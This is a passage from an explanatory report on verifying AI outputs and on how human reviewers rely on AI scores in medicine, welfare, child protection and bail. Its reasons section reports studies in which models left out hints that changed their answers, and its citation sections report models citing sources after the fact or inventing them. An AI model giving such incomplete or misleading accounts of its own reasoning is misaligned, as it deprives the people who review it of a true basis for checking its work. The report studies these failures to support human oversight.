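For each citation, the doctor can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is reliable enough for this use, and whether the system used it. The trial exists and may be excellent, but it does not support the claim about the dose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) warns that a displayed citation often establishes only that the source exists, and sometimes does not establish even that.

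### How citations get into the text

Most systems that cite sources search before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, numbers the best ones and gives them to the model. The model then writes an answer and puts a passage number after each statement.

In other systems, the model first writes from what it learned in training, and a search then looks for documents that match its sentences. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a citation found this way can't show where the answer came from. Command R+, the model they studied, mixes the two methods. It picks the documents to cite, writes an answer without citations and then writes a version with them. A reader usually can't tell from the screen which method produced a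 citation.

A model with access to a search tool may not use it. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models through developer interfaces. GPT-5.4-mini searched for only 50.3% of them. When it didn't search, it still wrote a substantial answer, but without citations. Across the three models, 19.8% of responses had no citation, compared with 7.3% for the consumer products. A hospital that builds its own tool on one of these models may therefore get fewer sources than its staff are used to seeing from a public chatbot.

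The list of sources is also not a full record of the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research showing that the pages a system appears to visit can differ from those it cites. The system may have opened a study that contradicts its recommendation without citing it.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. The antibiotic recommendation has four citations, three of which support their claims, so its precision is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. It makes five claims, three of which have a supporting citation, so its recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

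A supplier who quotes only precision can hide a lack of evidence. Deleting the citation to the trial would raise precision to 100%, but the claim about the dose would still be unsupported and recall would stay at 60%.

Recall weights every claim equally, even though the two unsupported claims here are the ones most likely to harm the patient. A model can also raise its recall by citing sources for things nobody doubts. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The response had three citations for the novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for the actual answer, "three months".

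Results for claims look much better than results for whole answers. If each claim has a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has only a 35% chance of being fully supported. (Some studies also use "precision" and "recall" for something else, namely how well a system's reference list matches an expert's.)

### Whether the source exists

The first audits, in 2023, dealt mainly with invented references. One of them was *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*. Invented references are less common now that many systems search for sources, but they still occur.

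In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that ten models and research agents gave in answer to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages. The worst result came from a Gemini research agent that cited 113 links per question, so a long list of sources is not evidence of careful sourcing.

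In a second test, with three models and 32 academic fields, the models did poorly in medicine, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the models a link-checking tool cut confirmed failures to below 1% overall, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but checking links takes little enough effort that any provider could do it before a reviewer sees the answer.

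The best-known cases of fabricated citations are in court filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted over 1,000 such filings. They also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations has an 87% chance of containing at least one such error, if the errors are independent.

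### Whether the source supports the claim

Checking whether a source supports a statement is harder because somebody has to read the source. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare statements with their sources and had doctors validate the results. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported.

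In 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries put common news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW (2025), journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers. This category is broader than lack of support, so the figure can't be compared with the medical one.

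Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached very different figures in early 2026. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches over 40 days and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not mention the other 7.0%.

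Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, used over 4,000 difficult factual questions and found that 33% of claims lacked support. It estimated that 91% of the summaries gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The gap between 11% and 33% probably has more than one cause. Google objected that Oumi's questions don't resemble real searches. Oumi also compared each claim only with the text fragments that Google's links highlight, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A reader who reads the whole page will therefore find support more often than Oumi's figure suggests.

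The Oumi study also shows that answers can become more accurate and harder to verify at the same time. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. A missing source is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, but it leaves the reviewer with nothing to check the claim against.

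Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, also make statements that don't match the sources they cite. In *ReportBench* (2025), 79% of the cited statements in OpenAI's reports and 73% of those in Gemini's matched their source.

### Automated citation checkers

A second model can compare claims with sources, but it tends to miss the errors that people would also find hard to catch. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted them in controlled ways. When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models accepted the wrong page because it covered the right topic.

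Legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim, but that can't account for most of the misses. The strictest settings, which asked the models to verify support on the cited page, caught more errors but also flagged more valid citations.

False alarms are a serious problem for checkers that search legal databases themselves. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5, working this way, caught 84.4% of errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, so these figures imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct. Around a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In a document with fewer errors, a smaller share of flags would be correct, just as most fraud flags are wrong because fraud is rare.

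Reviewers have good reason to start with the sources a checker flags, but skipping a source because the checker approved it is unwise, especially if the claim is important.

### Whether the source is reliable for this use

A cited source can be real and support the claim but still be the wrong authority for it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough in law, because a blog post, a dissenting opinion and a binding statute do not justify the same claims. A judgment may come from another jurisdiction or have been overturned. In medicine, a guideline may be out of date, or written for children when the patient is an adult.

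An AI summary can cite good sources and still be inaccurate. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cite are more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results, but that a site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the overview's claims. A reviewer who recognises a respected journal in the list still has to check what the article says.

Even respectable sources may cite invented ones. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit in The Lancet that found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The audit covered 2.5 million papers, so about one in 900 was affected, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

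Asking a second chatbot to confirm an answer adds less evidence than it seems to. Peng and Feng note that two systems may draw on the same documents or on copies of them, so their agreement may amount to only one piece of evidence. They concede that there is little direct evidence on how often this happens in health.

### Whether the system used the source

A cited source can support a claim that the model would have written without it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those supplied to the model, supports the statement and affected what the model wrote. They call a citation post-rationalised when the model produces an answer first and then finds a document to fit it.

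To test whether a model cites the documents it used, researchers had Command R+ answer real questions using Wikipedia passages. They then added a few words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. The added words gave no new information, so a model that cited what it had used would have had no reason to switch. But when the words were added to a relevant document that the first answer had not cited, the model cited that document in 57% of the cases in which the same statement reappeared. When they were added to a random document, it cited that document in 12% of such cases.

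Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, though the article about Ledger was still available. The citation changed in this way for 14% and 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third and 3% on a set of web pages.

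Khan and Bhuyan also checked what happened without the added words. In one version of the test, they added words to passages that the answer already cited for something else. The model had cited all of these passages before the change, and it still cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases afterward, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words caused the citations.

The experiments show that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but not that the original citations were unfaithful or that the answers came from the model's training. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may simply be following instructions when it cites one that now contains those words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

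For a doctor deciding about one patient, whether the cited source backs the recommendation (support) matters more than whether the model used that source to produce it (faithfulness). If the guideline says that antibiotic A works, the doctor can rely on the guideline regardless of how the model came to cite it. Faithfulness matters to the hospital that maintains the system. Suppose the hospital replaces the guideline with a new version that shortens the recommended course from seven days to five. If the model's answer comes from its training, the model may keep recommending seven days and cite the new guideline for it.

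The hospital can test for this by changing the number in a copy of the guideline and rerunning the question. If the model still writes "seven days" and cites the altered copy, the number did not come from that copy. Training a model to be more accurate may not fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three models that had been trained to search by being rewarded for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it started from, though the study could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

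### Tracing an output to training data

Training-data attribution, unlike source attribution, means identifying which of the texts a model learned from most influenced an output. In principle, researchers could remove a text, retrain the model and see what changes. This takes far too much computation for a large model, so they estimate the effect.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust a model slightly to make a text it has generated more or less likely, then measure which training texts it becomes better or worse at predicting. They describe finding the most influential data as an open problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) more simply looks up the training passages most similar to the output, which it calls a proxy rather than a causal account. *On Representational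 and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method gives the answer they want.

These methods can help a developer investigate whether a model is drawing on a company's private documents, or find a bad text that may be causing a recurring error. The doctor can't use them to check whether half a dose is safe, because an influential training text may be false, and the model may not have needed any single text to produce the claim.

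### Testing the reasons a model writes

Written reasons raise the same questions as citations, including whether they played any part in producing the recommendation. Suppose a language model reads a benefit claim and recommends suspending payments because two bank statements are missing. To find out whether something else influenced it, a researcher can run a hint test:

1. Ask the model about the file and record its recommendation and reasons.
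2. Add a hint, such as "the previous caseworker suspected fraud", and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the recommendation changes to the one the hint suggests.
4. Check whether the reasons mention the hint.

If the model switches from "pay" to "suspend" when a hint is added, but gives only bank statements as its reason, it has left out the hint, which probably made the difference. The researcher also has to ask the original question several times without the hint, because a model may change its answer by chance. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations switch with the hint and 20 switch in the same direction without it, the hint accounts for only about 80 of the switches.

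Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both reasoning models are now old. Problems also appear without hints. Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study by Zhichao Xu and colleagues in which the written reasoning of two search agents did not always match the searches they ran, the information they found or the answers they gave.

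Results depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses three other models to judge whether the written reasoning depends on the hint. If a model writes that it will ignore the caseworker's suspicion and then recommends suspension anyway, its reasoning would fail this test but pass a simple search for the word "caseworker".

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. An explanation can omit one influence and still describe others correctly. For example, the missing statements and the caseworker's suspicion may both have counted, with neither enough alone. The model's stated reason would then be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication, but the omission is still a problem for a claimant if it hides the influence of a colleague's hunch.

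Researchers can also change an input that the reasons do mention. If adding the two missing statements leaves the recommendation at "suspend", the officer knows that their absence was not necessary for the recommendation. Their absence may still have contributed, since a file can contain two sufficient reasons. A model that passes a test with one hint may fail with another, so a good result covers only the influences tested.

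### Judging a reason on its merits

A reviewer can assess a stated reason without knowing what produced it. People often reach a conclusion by instinct and find the argument later, and others can still assess the argument. Suppose a model recommends refusing a benefit because the claimant's income is €1,900 a month and the limit is €1,800. An officer can check the payslip and the rule. If both figures are right and the rule has no exceptions, the refusal is correct, however the model reached it.

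Checking the merits is enough here because the officer can verify every step and has no judgement left to make. It can work in medicine too. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* has experts list the steps needed to reach an answer and counts how many of them a model's rationale contains. A rationale with five of six necessary steps scores 83%. A doctor can use the score to see whether the argument is missing a step, but not to learn how the model reached its answer.

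Checking that the stated reasons are accurate isn't enough when they are only some of the relevant reasons. "Two bank statements are missing" may be true and relevant, but it doesn't settle whether to suspend payments, and there may be equally strong reasons not to. Suppose 100 claimants have the same two statements missing, and the model recommends suspension for 40 of the 50 with foreign names and 5 of the other 50. Every reason it gives for a suspension could be accurate, so an officer would find the fault only by comparing the files or by changing the names and running the files again.

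Showing that a stated reason is sound also doesn't tell a claimant why the system treated them as it did. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a sound argument that played no part in the decision wouldn't meet the requirement.

### Evidence the recommendation leaves out

All these checks cover only what the model wrote, so a recommendation could have perfect precision and recall and still omit the one trial in which antibiotic A damaged patients' kidneys.

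Research agents often miss much of the relevant literature. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and three newer agents found at most 25%. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) objects that human reference lists are not a reliable standard. An expert may cite a paper out of habit and overlook a better one, so an agent that misses 79% of the list may not have missed 79% of the important papers. But a doctor can't assume that the missing papers were unimportant.

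Tools built for medical evidence can miss studies too. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* discusses a tool for screening studies whose sensitivity fell to about 0.79 on one dataset, so it missed roughly one relevant study in five. The article recommends including a short statement of which databases and dates the tool searched and what it could not reach, such as articles behind a paywall.

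A hospital can estimate how many relevant studies its tool misses by having a librarian search independently on a few topics. If the librarian finds ten relevant studies and the tool found six of them, the tool is finding about 60%. The estimate will be too high if both searches use the same database, because they will tend to miss the same studies.

### Checking one cited recommendation

For the antibiotic recommendation, a doctor or pharmacist could proceed as follows:

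1. Mark the claims that would change the decision if they were false. Here the most dangerous are the kidney dose and the interactions with other medicines, so the check starts with them.
2. Compare the facts about the patient with the record, including the date of the kidney test. A perfect set of citations is no help if the test result belongs to someone else.
3. Find each source. If a link is dead, search for the title, because pages move and models sometimes get a real title slightly wrong. If the source can't be found, treat the claim as uncited.
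4. Read the passage that is supposed to support the claim and the text around it. Compare the patients, the dose, the outcome and how certain the wording is. The trial fails at this step because its patients had healthy kidneys.
5. Check that the source is current and applies here. The FDA's advice that software should identify and date its sources makes this much quicker.
6. Search for omitted evidence. Look for the latest guideline on pneumonia in patients with weak kidneys, safety warnings about antibiotic A, and the case for the best alternative. Use at least one database that the tool didn't search, and word the search neutrally, since "antibiotic A safe kidneys" will tend to find reassurance.
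7. Cross out the claims that failed and see whether the action still follows from the rest. Without the dose and interaction claims, the doctor has good evidence that antibiotic A would work and none that it is safe for this patient.

The full procedure takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers took between 10 and 60 minutes per review. A ward doctor can't spend that long on every prescription, but the hospital can check the guideline, the resistance figures and the length of treatment once for all patients. The doctor then only has to check the patient's details, the dose and the interactions, and a call to the pharmacist may settle the last two faster than a search.

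## Whether reviewers read outputs correctly in practice

A benefits office can give its officers calibrated scores, a sensible threshold and a clear screen, and still not know whether the officers read the output correctly. The four common ways to find out each miss something.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Whether reviewers can say what an output means | Whether they use that knowledge with a real file open |
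| Agreement with the system | How often the decision matches the output | Whether the output was right, and whether the reviewer would have decided the same without it |
| Appropriate reliance | How often reviewers follow right advice and reject wrong advice | Their reasons, and outputs that are neither right nor wrong |
| Signal detection | How well reviewers tell cases apart, separately from how readily they flag them | Whether that readiness suits the costs of each mistake |

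Only comprehension questions measure interpretation directly. An office could ask, "Of every 100 flagged claims here, about how many are fraudulent?" An officer who answers 95 has misread the flag. One who correctly answers 15 may understand the flag or may have memorised the number, so it is better to ask what the same flag would mean in a unit where 10% of claims are fraudulent. There, about two flags in three would be right. Even an officer who passes this test may treat a flag as near proof when busy.

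Reviewers' agreement with the AI's output is more informative if they also record a decision before seeing it, as in the test for banks that rely on credit scores. Even then, agreement doesn't show whether the reviewers who changed their decisions made better ones.

Appropriate reliance does take account of whether the tool or the reviewer was right. Suppose a tool's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. An officer who always follows the tool agrees with it 100% of the time and makes 20 mistakes. A colleague who follows 72 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones agrees with it only 80% of the time but makes 16 mistakes. This measure suits a tool that recommends an action or a diagnosis better than one that gives a risk score, because a 15% risk of fraud isn't necessarily wrong if the claimant turns out to be honest.

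### Telling cases apart and being ready to flag them

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between a person's ability to tell cases apart and the amount of evidence the person wants before flagging one. It starts from the hit rate, H, which is the share of fraudulent claims that an officer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of honest claims that the officer flags.

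d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d' means the officer separates fraudulent from honest claims better. The criterion, c, measures caution. It is positive for an officer who wants strong evidence before flagging a claim and negative for one who flags claims readily.

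Suppose an office tries out two new screens, with these results:

| Screen | Fraudulent claims flagged (H) | Honest claims flagged (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red alert | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Table of past cases | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |

The table of past cases makes officers better at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones. Among 1,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, officers using the table catch eight more frauds than they do with the current screen and flag 72 fewer honest claimants. With the red alert, they catch 15 more frauds but also flag 171 more honest claimants, which they could have achieved with the current screen by flagging claims on weaker evidence. A manager who counts only the frauds caught will choose the red alert.

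The formulas assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of case, and they don't work for an officer who flags every fraudulent claim, because z(100%) is infinite. They also don't show the right value of c, which, like an action threshold, depends on the base rate and how harmful mistakes are.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures to compare ways of presenting AI help. The study asked 290 people in the UK whether a certain theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI's answers, which came from GPT-4, were right 70% of the time. Participants did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without.

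| What participants saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

All three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Neither their accuracy nor their d' differed significantly from the other groups'. For someone with a d' of 1 and a c of 1.16, the study's baseline, a change of −0.34 in c would raise the share of present themes they recognised from 25% to 37%, and the share of absent themes they wrongly reported from 5% to 9%.

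Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because an accuracy test would not reveal it. It wasn't necessarily harmful here, since people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (a baseline of 1.16) and the recommendations moved them closer to the neutral point. In an office, though, a change of screen could in effect lower the threshold for accusing someone without anybody having decided to do so.

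The screen without a recommendation seems to be the safest, but the margin of error around its estimate of −0.09 includes a shift as large as the one from a plain recommendation. Participants also took longer with this screen, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

### Mammograms that the AI got wrong

Similar changes in readiness may affect specialists. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later the same readers interpreted the same 60 cases with a commercial tool, Lunit, which marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong:

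| AI result | Cases | Readers' median result without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative (missed a cancer) | 14 | Found 71% of the cancers | Found 39% |
| False positive (marked a healthy breast) | 14 | Cleared 21% of the women | Cleared 39% |
| True positive | 26 | | |
| True negative | 6 | | |

In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, a typical reader found ten of the cancers without the AI and only five or six with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to explain all the additional missed cancers, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

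The false positives don't fit a simple story of readers following the AI. If they had trusted its marks, they would have recalled more healthy women for tests, but they recalled fewer. Across these 28 cases, readers became less willing to recall anyone. Treating the medians as the results of one reader, c rises from about −0.7 to 0, while d' falls by about 0.3. (Both values of d' are below zero, which can happen when a study selects difficult cases.)

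The scores beside the marks may have contributed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's images with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out a region when they worked alone, and two did so with the AI. They may have found a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring. That would be correct only if few regions with that score are cancers, which nobody can tell from the number alone.

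The study doesn't show that the AI made readers worse overall. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases and missed 14 of the 40 cancers, far more errors than a useful product would make. Suppose a tool misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and readers find 39 of those 100 instead of 71. They miss 32 more cancers, but would offset that loss if the tool's marks raised their detection rate on the other 900 by about four percentage points. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy on mammograms.

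Some of the change could also have come from repetition, because everyone read the cases without AI first and no group read them twice without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI. More experienced readers might do better because they know a tool's weaknesses, or might check it less after seeing it succeed for years.

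### What caseworkers said about scores

Researchers seldom hear professionals discuss a score while deciding a real case. Eiermann and colleagues did so in Douglas County by transcribing 41 screening team meetings, which covered 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The scores ranged from 1 to 20 and showed a child's predicted risk of removal. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see them. Those teams discussed the family's records and the new report before opening the score.

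Caseworkers welcomed very high or very low scores that matched their own view, and they never questioned a score that agreed with it. They had little use for scores in the middle. One team that was unsure about a complicated case saw a score of 8 and found that it reflected their uncertainty. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middle scores "useless".

Treating a score of 8 as neutral is a misreading, because the score is a rank and an 8 meant less than a 5% chance of removal. Caseworkers discussed only the score, not the removal rates beside it. They were partly right, because the rates differ only moderately in the middle of the scale, so it matters little whether a child scores 10 or 12.

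When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained it away. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns about parental substance use were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to re-examine cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child.

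They also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions to investigate. This is weaker evidence than the transcripts because the estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a seventh of the odds at a score of 1 to three times as high. A weak relationship also wouldn't prove that caseworkers misread the scores, since the decision often depends on the new allegation, which the model never receives.

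### Why the score mattered more elsewhere

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different result from a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them. Little changed for lower-risk children. Families in the score group had fewer later reports of maltreatment, and there was no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

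Several things could explain the contrast with Douglas County:

- **Timing:** Douglas County's teams saw the score after forming a view, which they then defended. Northampton's supervisors received it with the records.
- **The decision:** Douglas County's teams had to choose whether to investigate, and the law or the allegation often settled that. Northampton's supervisors were choosing which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a ranking is well suited to that.
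- **The evidence:** A trial with thousands of referrals can detect changes that are nearly invisible in 207 discussions. If a score changes three decisions in 100, a researcher reading transcripts will conclude that it hardly matters.

The last explanation probably accounts for part of the gap. Eiermann and colleagues note that in the larger trial in Douglas County, caseworkers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Deciding between the other two explanations would require a trial that varied when people see the score.

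More children in the score group went into foster care, and children may be less likely to be reported again simply because they no longer live at home. Fewer later reports therefore don't necessarily mean less maltreatment.

A randomised trial in another Colorado county provides better evidence about harm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) linked the trial, which tested a similar 1-to-20 tool, to hospital records for 4,681 children. When teams had access to the tool, children had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, though the margin of error runs from 43% fewer to 2% more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and that result was statistically significant.

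Teams in this trial investigated the same share of families as before and no more of those with high scores, so they weren't following the scores more closely. Like their counterparts in Douglas County, they seem to have discussed only the score and never the probability on the screen. But investigations shifted towards children who were later harmed. Notes from the discussions suggest this happened because teams had the family's history already summarised in one number, and so paid more attention to things like family structure and recent changes at home.

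A manager who measured agreement would have concluded that this tool had no effect. The trial also shows that a score can help people who don't treat it as a forecast, if it directs their attention to the right questions.

A tool's effects can fade, however. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western US county where, for technical reasons, teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations, seeing the scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals but had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effect was strongest in the early months, so a 14-month trial may overstate a tool's effect after several years.

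### A judge who agreed more often

Reviewers can also agree with a tool more often without making better decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had just been arrested. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which grades the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit.

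The researchers counted bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a crime after release without it, and release without bail as a mistake if the person then committed one. Nobody can observe what people given bail would have done without it. But the assignment was random, so the share of people who would not reoffend if released without bail should be the same with and without the tool. Each of these people is either given bail unnecessarily or rightly released without it. If the tool raises the share rightly released by three percentage points, it must lower the share given unnecessary bail by the same amount. The trial can therefore measure the change in mistakes without knowing their total.

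Across 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. The rate of mistaken decisions did not change significantly. The judge still departed from the recommendation in more than a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. There was no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge recognize when to depart from it.

If judges had followed the tool more often, their decisions would have been worse by some standards, because the tool alone would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone is preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, so the final analysis may differ.

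### Scores that were wrong by accident

A fault in a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an early, accidental test of whether professionals notice bad scores. From 2016, the county's hotline used the tool to score reports from 1 to 20. The database sometimes returned zeros in place of real values, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low, and nobody had told them which ones were wrong.

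Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They still investigated risky cases that had received misleadingly low scores. Staff could read the same records as the model and had also heard the caller's account, so they could judge a case correctly even when a missing value made its score wrong.

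Staff showed a slight tendency to follow wrong scores only when the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more. In these cases, they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation. This doesn't necessarily mean they misunderstood the scores, since the rule made disagreeing with a score more work than agreeing with it.

The hotline staff resisted wrong scores much better than the mammography readers resisted missing marks. Many of the errors in Allegheny County were small, which limits the comparison, but the difference in information may also matter. Hotline workers had facts that the model lacked, whereas radiologists look at the same image as the AI and have no claim to examine and reject when it marks nothing.

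### Misreading a score or knowing more than the model

A caseworker who sets a score aside may have misread it or may know something that the model doesn't. Agreement rates can't separate the two, but stated reasons can help if somebody compares them with the model's list of inputs. Caseworkers in Douglas County gave reasons of both kinds:

| Caseworkers' view | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The score doesn't reflect the injury in the new report | Correct. The new report is not an input |
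| The score counts allegations against a parent the child doesn't stay with overnight | A good reason for doubt, if the caseworker has the family's arrangements right |
| The family is already working with social workers | A possible reason not to open another case, but not evidence that the score is wrong |
| The parents' court record must have raised the score | Wrong. The model does not use parents' criminal records |
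| A 12 is neutral | Wrong. The score is a rank |

The caseworkers looked for flaws only in scores they disagreed with, so even a correct reason for doubting a score could still serve as an excuse to dismiss it. A low score that supports a decision to close a case also leaves out the injury in the new report, so it deserves the same doubt.

An office can check whether its reviewers' doubts help them spot wrong flags by following up the cases. Suppose officers receive 200 fraud flags, dismiss 100 and pursue the rest, and auditors then check all 200 claims. If the auditors find fraud in five of the dismissed claims and 25 of the pursued ones, the officers used relevant information that the flags did not capture. If they find 15 frauds in each group, the officers' reasons did not help them tell which flags were wrong, even if each reason sounded sensible.

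This test is harder in child protection because the decision affects the result. Officials can hardly remove a child from a family they never investigate, so closing a case will always seem correct if it is judged by removals. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used, are a better check because they don't depend on what the agency decided.

### Whether training helps

None of these trials compared trained reviewers with untrained ones, so the evidence on training is indirect. Douglas County's caseworkers had three hours of compulsory training, which covered the data behind the scores. Afterwards, some still didn't know which records the tool used or what its scores meant, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Usually one person in the room could explain the scores, which may be enough for a team but not for a reviewer working alone.

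The Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills's trial learned from worked examples. In one, a child has no history but there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the team to investigate whatever the score. In another, a child with a long history may have a high score, but the team shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool only summarised history. Examples like these probably teach more than a description of the model, because they show when to set a score aside. But the two counties differed in many other ways, so their results can't establish that.

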